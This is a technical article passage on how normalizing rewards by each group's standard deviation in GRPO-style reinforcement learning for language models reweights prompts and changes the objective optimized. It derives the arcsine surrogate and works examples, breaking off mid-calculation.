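# Bias from normalizing rewards separately within prompts, tasks or groups in reinforcement learning from feedback

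## How rewards are turned into training updates

Reinforcement learning from feedback adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a second model trained on human judgments, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Many current algorithms compare each reward with the others for the same prompt, and often they also divide by the spread of those rewards. The division changes how much each prompt counts in training relative to the others, usually without anyone intending it.

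### The training loop

The model under training is the *policy*. For a prompt $x$ it defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the common algorithms to four steps: pick prompts from a corpus, have the model generate a set of responses to each, have an outside source label the responses, and fine-tune the model on the results. The fine-tuning step needs a number for each response that says how strongly to make it more or less likely. This number is the *advantage*, $A$. With $B$ prompts in a batch and $G$ responses to each, the update is

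$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{BG}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_{b,i}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{b,i}\mid x_b),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which statisticians call the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response $y$ fastest. A positive advantage moves the policy along it and a negative one moves the policy the other way.

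The $G$ responses to one prompt form a *group* of size $G$. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), $G$ was 64. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, but the reward usually arrives only once, at the end. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that the whole response is therefore best treated as a single action, and the derivations below treat it that way.

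### The score-function gradient and its baseline

The stated goal of most such runs is a high average reward. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write it as a nested average, over prompts on the outside and over responses on the inside:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big(J_x(\theta)\big),\qquad J_x(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

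If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $J_x$ is simply the success probability $p$ on that prompt.

Climbing $J$ requires its gradient, and the reward function offers no help, since a program that compares two numbers has no useful derivative. The policy does have one. Because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, we can multiply and divide by $\pi$ inside the sum:

$$\nabla J_x=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big).$$

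The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so averaging reward times score over a sample of them gives an unbiased estimate, called the score-function gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, trains the policy with this estimate, using the raw reward as the advantage.

REINFORCE is right on average and noisy in any single step. Suppose a grader awards 10 points to bad answers and 11 to good ones. Every sampled response then has a large positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of whatever the policy happened to produce. Over many samples these pushes cancel, leaving only the one-point difference, but a group of eight responses will not cancel them well. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from each reward. This leaves the expected update alone as long as $b$ does not depend on the response it applies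 to:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1 for any parameters, so their gradients add up to zero. The baseline can differ between prompts, and a good choice for each prompt is the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Nobody knows that average exactly, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm in earlier work on human feedback, estimates it with a learned value model, a second network that predicts the reward to come. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO must hold up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a fixed reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* also criticizes this memory use and adds that a value model is hard to train accurately at every token when only the last token carries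 a reward. Since the trainer already samples several responses per prompt, their mean reward can replace the value model's prediction.

### Centering by the group mean

Subtracting the group's mean reward is *centering*. There is a small catch in it, because the group mean includes the reward of the very response under evaluation, so it is not independent of that response. The clean alternative is to leave that reward out and average the remaining $G-1$:

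$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The other responses are independent draws, so this baseline is constant with respect to response $i$ and the estimate stays exactly unbiased. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models, uses $r_i-b_i$ as the advantage.

The two versions turn out to be nearly the same thing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the proof in one line. The sum of all rewards in the group is $r_i+(G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is $\bar r=\frac{1}{G}\big(r_i+(G-1)b_i\big)$, and therefore

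$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

For four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, group-mean centering gives advantages of 0.75 and three times −0.25, while the leave-one-out rule gives 1 and three times −1/3. Each group-mean advantage is three quarters of its leave-one-out counterpart. In general, centering by the mean of a group of $G$ responses yields, in expectation, the true gradient times $(G-1)/G$. This factor is one half for pairs, 7/8 for groups of eight and 63/64 for DeepSeek's groups of 64. A larger learning rate can compensate for this if every prompt has the same group size. If a run instead samples four responses for some prompts and 64 for others, and centers each group by its own mean, the prompts with four responses get about three quarters of the weight of those with 64.

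Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out update in a way that makes its meaning plainer. It equals the average, over all pairs of responses in the group, of

$$\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big).$$

Each pair of responses shifts probability from the worse one to the better one, in proportion to the difference in their rewards. Adding ten points to every reward therefore does not change the update. Zhou and colleagues also show that estimating the baseline, instead of using the policy's true average reward, adds an error that shrinks with the square of the group size, while the main sampling error shrinks only in proportion to the group size. They consider the added error negligible by 64 responses. Centering therefore has few drawbacks, since it needs no additional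 model, reduces noise and leaves the training goal unchanged.

### The GRPO advantage

GRPO centers the rewards and then divides by their standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation is called *scaling*. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, and centering gives each correct response 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.43, so scaling turns these into 1.73 and −0.58. When all rewards in a group are equal, the centered rewards are all zero. Such a group is called *silent* because it contributes nothing to the update. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

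The baseline proof does not carry over to scaling. A subtracted constant drops out of the expectation because the scores average to zero, but a divisor multiplies the part that remains. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the scaled update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of average reward, and Davis and Recht derive the objective it follows instead when rewards are 0 or 1. The bias disappears without the division. RLOO does not divide, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the division from GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, naming the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". RLOO and Dr. GRPO are both *unscaled updates*, and by the identity above their advantages differ only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$.

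The complete GRPO loss also includes clipping, which limits how far repeated updates on one batch of responses can move the policy, and a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. Bay and Yearick omit both when they study the advantage, reasoning that neither affects its expectation at the first update after sampling, when the policy being updated is still the one that generated the responses. DeepSeek's original run made only one update per round of sampling, so omitting clipping makes little difference there.

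GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens, which introduces a separate bias. According to Liu and colleagues, short correct responses get a larger push per token and long incorrect ones get a milder penalty, so the policy drifts toward long wrong answers. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, which has no group scaling. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the effect in GRPO to be modest, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step, and finds it more serious in a related algorithm, GSPO. Length division changes the balance among responses and tokens, whereas division by the standard deviation multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor and so changes the balance among prompts. A trainer can keep either and drop the other, but Dr. GRPO drops both, so comparing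 a GRPO run with a Dr. GRPO run is not enough to tell which division caused a difference.

### Why anyone divides

*DeepSeekMath* argues for replacing the value model with the group's mean reward. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, but gives no separate reason for doing so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same formula to train the reasoning models that made GRPO famous, and much of the field copied the formula.

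Still, scaled advantages do not depend on the units of the reward. Multiplying every score by ten leaves them unchanged, so a learning rate that works with one grader has a fair chance of working with another. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defends this scaling as a form of reward shaping that keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. The idea also has a longer history in deep reinforcement learning. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games and normalized each game's returns by a running mean and standard deviation. Their stated aim was to give all the games a similar influence on learning, because games with large scores otherwise dominated it. The agent's median score rose from about 60% to 111% of the human level.

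If every prompt shares one grader, a single divisor for the whole batch removes the dependence on units just as well as a separate divisor for each prompt, and it treats all prompts alike. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning typically normalized advantages across an entire batch. Separate divisors add protection only when graders' units differ between prompts, and they also change how much each prompt matters.

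### Prompts as strata

Survey statistics has a vocabulary for this. A statistician who wants the average income of a country may sample each region separately, summarize each one, and combine the regional averages using each region's share of the population. The regions are *strata*, and the shares are weights that the statistician can state and defend. A training run has the same structure, with prompts as the strata:

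$$J=\sum_x w_x J_x,\qquad \nabla J=\sum_x w_x\,\nabla J_x,$$

where $w_x$ is the frequency with which the run draws prompt $x$. (A task or a type of behavior can be a stratum too, if the trainer samples and summarizes it separately.) Someone chose these weights, if only by assembling the data set. An unscaled update respects them. A scaled update multiplies each prompt's gradient by a further factor, its *implied weight*, which in large groups is close to one over the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) observes that this factor depends on the sampled responses and on the current policy. It therefore moves during training, as if the population shares of the regions changed with each new round of interviews.

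Two prompts with two responses each are enough to see the consequence.

| | Rewards | Centered | Standard deviation | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 and 1 | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| Prompt B | 0.70 and 0.72 | −0.01 and +0.01 | 0.01 | −1 and +1 |

On prompt A, the choice of response decides between failure and success, while on prompt B it changes the reward by only 0.02. Without scaling, A's advantages are fifty times as large as B's, in proportion to how much each prompt can add to the average reward. Scaling makes the two prompts' advantages identical. With two responses per prompt, this happens whatever the rewards are, because scaling keeps only the sign of their difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Larger groups preserve more information about the rewards, but a group with four rewards of 0 and four of 1 still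 gets the same advantages as one with four of 0.70 and four of 0.72.

Such gaps arise in ordinary training. *Learning When to Think* (2026) considers a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning, to discourage needless length. If all the responses to an easy prompt are correct, plain 0/1 rewards would give each of them an advantage of zero. The length discount makes their rewards differ slightly, and scaling enlarges these differences into full-size advantages. The easy prompt then affects the policy about as much as one that the policy solves only some of the time. The paper's remedy was to center the rewards without scaling them.

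Treating the two prompts equally makes sense if prompt B's grader compresses all scores, from hopeless to excellent, into the range from 0.70 to 0.72. A small gap in reward then reflects a large difference in quality, and scaling corrects for the compression. But if both prompts are graded on the same scale, so that a point means the same difference in quality on each, scaling discards information about how much the responses differ. The standard deviation is 0.01 in either case, so the trainer cannot tell from the group's rewards which case applies.

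## Working out what a normalized update optimizes

Scaling introduces a bias that depends on how much each prompt's rewards vary. For 0/1 rewards, we can write down the function that a scaled run optimizes instead of average reward. The derivation is shortest for very large groups, where the group's mean and standard deviation approach their true values under the current policy, $J_x$ and $\sigma_x$. We assume fresh samples at every step and ignore clipping and the KL penalty.

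### The weight in very large groups

With the true mean and standard deviation in place, the expected scaled update for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{r-J_x}{\sigma_x}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)=\frac{1}{\sigma_x}\,\nabla J_x .$$

The term with $J_x$ vanishes because the scores average to zero, as in the baseline proof, and the divisor stays. Adding up over prompts with their sampling frequencies $w_x$ turns the plain gradient $\sum_x w_x\nabla J_x$ into

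$$\sum_x \frac{w_x}{\sigma_x}\,\nabla J_x .$$

The trainer computes $\sigma_x$ from the rewards and then treats it as a constant, so the update contains no derivative of $\sigma_x$. The scaled update is therefore the ordinary gradient with each prompt's contribution weighted by $1/\sigma_x$, not the gradient of $J_x/\sigma_x$.

For 0/1 rewards, the average reward is the success probability $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt that the policy solves half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an implied weight of 2. At $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$, the standard deviation is about 0.22 and the weight about 4.6. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because changing the learning rate can offset any factor common to all prompts. A gain of one percentage point at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$ therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain at $p=0.5$.

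This weight depends on the policy only through $p$, so it is the slope of some function $h(p)$, and by the chain rule $h'(p)\,\nabla p=\nabla h(p)$. To find $h$, substitute $p=\sin^2\psi$. Then $dp=2\sin\psi\cos\psi\,d\psi$, the square root equals $\sin\psi\cos\psi$, and

$$h(p)=\int\frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\int 2\,d\psi=2\arcsin\sqrt p .$$

In the large-group limit, GRPO with 0/1 rewards performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. Davis and Recht derived this in 2025, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves it again and warns that a real run follows noisy estimates of the population quantities. The function rises from 0 at $p=0$ to $\pi$ at $p=1$ and is steepest at the two ends. Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the function, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10, even though both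 changes increase average accuracy by the same amount.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues call such a function a *surrogate reward*. On their reading, GRPO is RLOO applied to a transformed success probability, $F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The gradient of $F(p)$ is $F'(p)\,\nabla p$. Replacing $p$ in $F'(p)$ with the observed share of correct answers, and $\nabla p$ with its leave-one-out estimate, gives the GRPO update up to a constant. They distinguish this surrogate from the loss printed in *DeepSeekMath*, which averages over responses from an older copy of the policy. The surrogate is the function the updates increase when every batch is sampled from the current policy.

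Statisticians have long used the same arcsine to make noisy proportions easier to compare. The share of correct answers in $G$ attempts has variance $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on $p$. Applying $2\arcsin\sqrt{\cdot}$ to that share gives a number whose variance is close to $1/G$ at nearly any $p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether a transformation that stabilizes variance also stabilizes training.

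### A general result for 0/1 rewards

The arcsine is a limit, but the existence of an objective does not depend on large groups. Davis and Recht prove a result that covers every group size and almost every advantage rule in use for 0/1 rewards. Let $S_i$ be the number of correct answers among the *other* $G-1$ responses. Suppose response $i$ gets advantage $b_{S_i}$ if it is correct and $a_{S_i}$ if it is wrong, where the $a$'s and $b$'s can be any numbers. GRPO fits this form, since the group's mean and standard deviation depend only on how many answers are correct. The expected update is then $\kappa(p)\,\nabla p$, with

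$$\kappa(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

The proof starts by fixing the count at $S_i=s$, which makes the advantage $a_s+(b_s-a_s)R_i$, where $R_i$ is the 0/1 reward. Because the response is independent of the others, $a_s$ acts as a baseline and drops out, and the remaining term contributes $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over the binomial distribution of $s$ gives the formula. Since $\kappa$ is a polynomial in $p$, it has an antiderivative $h$, and the expected update is the gradient of $h(p)$. If a correct answer never gets a lower advantage than a wrong one at the same count ($b_s\ge a_s$ for every $s$), $h$ never decreases.

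Centering alone is a good check. A correct answer gets $b_s=1-(s+1)/G$ and a wrong one gets $a_s=-s/G$. The gap is $(G-1)/G$ for every $s$, so $h(p)$ is $p$ times a constant, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also finds. For GRPO, the gap generally varies with $s$. Davis and Recht plot the resulting functions and find that they approach the arcsine as groups grow, but are flatter at ordinary group sizes. Increasing the small constant that implementations add to the denominator moves the objective closer to $p$, because the divisor becomes more nearly equal across prompts.

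With 0/1 rewards, scaling therefore never turns a single prompt's expected update away from $\nabla p$. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for GRPO and relies on it to select training problems. It looks for problems whose gradients point the same way as the average gradient on a trusted validation set, and it measures agreement by angle, so scaling a single training problem's gradient makes no difference. But when gradients from many problems are added, their lengths affect the direction of the sum, so scaling can still change the direction of the validation gradient.

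### Other divisors, other objectives

Dividing by something other than the standard deviation leads to a different function of $p$. For large groups, Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a rule for finding it. If an algorithm adds $\omega_+(p)$ times the mean gradient of the correct responses and subtracts $\omega_-(p)$ times the mean gradient of the incorrect ones, its objective has slope

$$F'(p)=\frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}.$$

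The following table gives the results for common rules. All weights are large-group values.

| Rule | Implied weight | Implied objective | Weight at $p=0.05$ | at $0.5$ | at $0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center only (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | $1$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Center, divide by standard deviation (GRPO) | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Center, divide by variance | $1/(p(1-p))$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
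| Center, divide by mean; or average the correct answers only | $1/p$ | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO advantage times the share of wrong answers | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 |

The fourth row has the simplest derivation. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over correct responses is $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the success probability. Rejection sampling, which discards wrong answers and fine-tunes on the right ones, therefore approximately maximizes $\log p$. The match is not exact because a group with no correct answer contributes nothing. Davis and Recht derive the exact function, whose slope is $(1-(1-p)^G)/p$ for groups of $G$ responses. With 16 responses, a prompt at $p=0.05$ gets a weight of about 11, instead of the $1/p=20$ it would get under $\log p$.

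*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a training method, MaxRL, which centers the rewards and divides them by their mean. Its rationale is a series,

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. Ordinary training on average reward keeps only the first term. Averaging the gradients of the correct answers in a group of $G$ keeps the first $G$ terms, and the centered version, which skips groups without a correct answer, keeps $G-1$. Sampling more responses thus changes the objective itself, whereas in RLOO it only reduces noise.

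MaxRL presents $\log p$ as the principled target because supervised learning maximizes the log-likelihood of the right label. Davis and Recht point out that the analogy with maximum likelihood holds only when a prompt has a single correct response, and they see no reason to prefer any transformation of $p$ over $p$ itself. MaxRL's setup partly answers the first objection by treating the chain of reasoning as a hidden variable and counting only the final answer as the output. A math problem then has one correct output, however many derivations lead to it. This answer works less well for programming tasks, where many different programs pass the tests. Even where the analogy holds, the use of log-likelihood in supervised learning does not establish that a gain of one percentage point on a hard prompt is worth a gain of twenty on an easy one.

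On hard prompts, GRPO's weight grows like $1/\sqrt p$, more slowly than the logarithm's $1/p$. As prompts get easier, the logarithm's weight keeps falling, to almost 1 at 95% success, while GRPO's rises again, to 4.6. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this second rise makes the policy's answers less varied when a data set contains many easy prompts. The weighting in the last row of the table removes the rise. Several training recipes produce this weighting by multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers, or doing something equivalent, to concentrate on hard prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the resulting objective is half of GRPO's arcsine plus the standard deviation of the reward. They interpret the second term as a regularizer that encourages the policy to keep some probability on alternative answers.

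### Do extreme prompts get too much weight or too little?

Papers disagree about which prompts GRPO favors. Liu and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation in Dr. GRPO because, they argued, it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, find that these prompts get disproportionately little weight, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) also describes groups with very high or very low pass rates as suppressed.

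An exact identity for a single group, due to Bay and Yearick, resolves the disagreement. Suppose $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, with $0<k<G$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the mean of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ the mean over the incorrect ones. The group's standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so a correct answer has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and an incorrect one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Write $\Delta$ for the difference $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$. Averaging advantage times gradient over the group, and recognizing $k(G-k)/G^2$ as $\sigma^2$, we get

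$$g=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}\,\Delta=\sigma\Delta .$$

So the GRPO update is $\sigma\Delta$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the difference between the mean gradients of correct and incorrect responses. This result doesn't rely on a large-group approximation. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2\Delta$.

In a group of eight answers, an even split between correct and incorrect gives $\sigma=0.5$, and a single correct answer gives $\sigma\approx0.33$. If the difference in mean gradients has the same length in both groups, the scaled update for the group with one correct answer is 66% as long as the one for the even group, while the unscaled update is only 44% as long. So very easy or very hard prompts produce smaller scaled updates than evenly split ones, as Li and colleagues observe, but these updates are still larger,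 relative to those on evenly split prompts, than they would be if the updates maximized average accuracy.

The two weights differ because they multiply different quantities. Li and colleagues' $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ multiplies the difference between the mean gradients of correct and incorrect responses, while the implied weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ multiplies $\nabla p$. In expectation, the mean gradient is $\nabla p/p$ for correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for incorrect ones, so their difference is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so both weights describe the same expected update. For a trainer who wants the highest average accuracy, $\nabla p$ is the right reference, and by that standard Liu and colleagues are correct.

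By Li and colleagues' own measure, Dr. GRPO worsens the imbalance they say it mitigates. At $p=0.05$, the factor on the gradient difference is 44% of its value at $p=0.5$ under GRPO, but only 19% under Dr. GRPO. Concern about neglected hard prompts is therefore not a reason to switch to Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues prefer to remove the factor altogether, so that $\omega_+=\omega_-=1$. By Thrampoulidis and colleagues' rule, the slope then becomes $1/p+1/(1-p)=1/(p(1-p))$, which is the log-odds row of the table. When Li and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the number of questions it always answered correctly quickly rose, and the number it never answered correctly fell. They take this as confirmation that GRPO's weighting is harmful. But the same result would be expected from any objective that weights prompts at $p=0.05$ or $p=0.95$ about five times as heavily as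 those at $p=0.5$, and it does not by itself show a gain in average accuracy.

### How much of the gradient moves on a real data set

How much this matters depends on how many prompts have success rates near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using each problem's success rate over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The rates cluster at both extremes, with 4.0% of the problems never solved and 7.2% always solved. They took the length of the expected update to be $p(1-p)$ without scaling and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with scaling, then computed each difficulty band's share of the total.

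| Success rate | Share without scaling | Share with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

Scaling nearly doubles the share of the extreme problems when groups are large, but the shift is much milder in practice. In a simulation with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick measured shares of 14.3% and 17.0% for extreme prompts, because in small groups on such prompts every answer often gets the same reward, and the group then adds nothing to the update. The calculation also assumes that the difference between correct and incorrect gradients has the same length for every problem. That is true in their simulation, where each prompt has its own single parameter. In a language model the length can vary between problems, and gradients from different problems can reinforce or cancel one another, so the table estimates how the weights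 on problems shift, not how a network's parameters move.

### Graded rewards may have no objective

Everything so far depends on the standard deviation of the rewards being a function of their mean. This holds when rewards take only two values, such as 0 and 1. When a grader gives partial credit, two policies can have the same mean reward but different standard deviations.

To see what this does, suppose that some function $F$ of the parameters did have the large-group scaled update as its gradient, so that $\partial F/\partial\theta_i=\frac1\sigma\,\partial J/\partial\theta_i$ for every parameter. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation makes no difference, and so

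$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\left(\frac1\sigma\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}\right)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\left(\frac1\sigma\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_j}\right).$$

The second derivatives of $J$ cancel, which leaves the condition

$$\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial\sigma}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

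The gradients of $\sigma$ and $J$ must be parallel, so any small change to the policy that leaves the average reward $J$ unchanged must also leave the spread $\sigma$ unchanged.

The condition can fail with only three possible answers. Let their rewards be 0, 1 and 3, and let the policy choose the second with probability $a$ and the third with probability $b$. Then $J=a+3b$ and $\sigma^2=a+9b-J^2$. The derivatives of $J$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 3, and those of $\sigma^2$ are $1-2J$ and $9-6J$. The condition requires $9-6J=3(1-2J)$, which simplifies to $9=3$. It therefore fails at every policy that gives all three answers some probability, so no function has this update as its gradient. The same holds for any other parameters that can vary $a$ and $b$ independently.

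A round trip through the possible policies shows the failure. If the three answers have probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.77, so each unit of additional average reward receives a credit of 1.29. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 also give an average of 1, but the standard deviation is 1.34 and the credit is only 0.75. Suppose the average rises slightly at the first policy, stays constant while the policy moves close to the second, falls by the same amount there, and stays constant while the policy returns to its starting point. The credit added for the rise is larger than the credit subtracted for the fall, so the total is positive, whereas an objective would have to return to its starting value.

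Dividing by the spread of rewards does little harm when there is one prompt and a large group. It doesn't change the direction of the update, so a small enough step still raises the average reward. But when several prompts share parameters and improving one can worsen another, the spreads affect how much the update favors each prompt. In general, the run as a whole then doesn't maximize any fixed score. With 0/1 rewards there is such a score, based on the arcsine of the square root of each prompt's success rate, so a trainer can decide whether it is acceptable.

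In small groups, scaling can change even the direction of the update for a single prompt. Yang and colleagues use the same rewards of 0, 1 and 3, with a policy that chooses each answer equally often and has one adjustable score (logit) per answer. The true gradient changes the three logits in the proportions −4, −1 and 5. With groups of two, where scaling keeps only the sign of each difference, the expected update has the proportions −1, 0 and 1. The middle answer's reward is below average, so the true gradient lowers its logit, but the scaled update leaves it unchanged on average. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) constructs a two-answer case in which scaled updates from small groups favor the answer with the lower average reward.

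### Stakes disappear

Scaling by the standard deviation also removes differences in reward size that a trainer may have set on purpose. Suppose the trainer awards 10 points for a correct answer about a drug dose and 1 point for a correct answer about film trivia. The factor of ten multiplies both the centered rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels in the division. If the two questions have the same success probability, the scaled update gives them the same implied weight, whereas the unscaled update would weight the dose question ten times as heavily.

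*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* has to avoid this cancellation because its method depends on a per-prompt reward multiplier. The paper aims to raise the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With a KL penalty and 0/1 rewards, this is equivalent to multiplying each prompt's rewards by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the success probability that the best policy under that objective would reach. For $k=4$, the multiplier is about 2 for a prompt with $p^*=0.2$ and 0.004 for one with $p^*=0.9$, about 500 times smaller. If these rewards are fed to GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier completely. The paper therefore applies the multiplier after the division, and notes that centering without scaling would also preserve it. Scaling within each prompt's group also leaves the sampling frequencies $w_x$ unchanged.

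With graded rewards, normalization only partly removes the effect of a nonlinear transformation. It cancels a shift or constant scaling of the rewards, but a transformation that widens the gap between good and excellent answers, for example, still changes the advantages within the group. Its effect on the prompt's weight relative to other prompts is again subject to division by the standard deviation.

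Normalization also affects the KL penalty, depending on where the trainer puts it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* distinguishes a penalty subtracted from the reward, which is scaled along with it, from one added to the loss after normalization, which is not scaled. In the second case, the implied weight multiplies only the reward term. Relative to the reward gradient, the penalty is then 2.3 times weaker for a prompt with a 5% success rate than for one with a 50% success rate, even though both have the same coefficient. Multiplying all rewards by ten would weaken the penalty's relative effect in an unscaled run, but scaling cancels the increase here, so the trainer has to change the coefficient instead.

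## When a changed objective changes the trained policy

Different objectives can produce the same model. Davis and Recht point out that if some policy can answer every prompt correctly with certainty, that policy maximizes the average of $h(p)$ for every increasing function $h$. Average accuracy, GRPO's arcsine and the logarithm then all have the same optimum. They compare the choice among these objectives to the choice between logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard classifiers with different loss functions. On data that a straight boundary separates perfectly, both losses lead to the same boundary. With only one prompt, the objectives agree even if no policy can answer it correctly every time, because $h(p)$ increases with $p$.

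The argument requires that the policy is flexible enough to act optimally on every prompt at once, that the objective contains only the reward, and that training reaches the maximum. Language-model training often violates at least one of these assumptions, and the objectives can then lead to different policies.

### Prompts that compete for the same parameters

Take two equally frequent prompts, A and B, and a policy with a single adjustable setting $t$ between 0 and 1. Raising $t$ improves B at A's expense:

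$$p_A=0.60-0.20t,\qquad p_B=0.02+0.10t.$$

Average accuracy is $0.31-0.05t$. Its slope is $\tfrac12(-0.20+0.10)=-0.05$ everywhere, so plain training lowers $t$ to 0 and ends with an average of 31%. Scaled training in large groups climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead, whose slope is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{-0.20}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}}+\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}}\right).$$

At $t=0$, the implied weights are 2.04 for prompt A and 7.14 for prompt B. The slope is therefore $\tfrac12(-0.408+0.714)=+0.153$, so scaled training moves away from the setting that maximizes accuracy.

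| $t$ | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Average accuracy | Slope of average accuracy | Slope of arcsine objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 31.0% | −0.05 | +0.153 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 4.5% | 29.8% | −0.05 | +0.040 |
| 0.47 | 50.6% | 6.7% | 28.7% | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 9.5% | 27.3% | −0.05 | −0.030 |
| 1 | 40% | 12% | 26.0% | −0.05 | −0.050 |

The slope is zero where $p_A(1-p_A)=4p_B(1-p_B)$. Substituting the two formulas gives

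$$0.24+0.04t-0.04t^2=0.0784+0.384t-0.04t^2,$$

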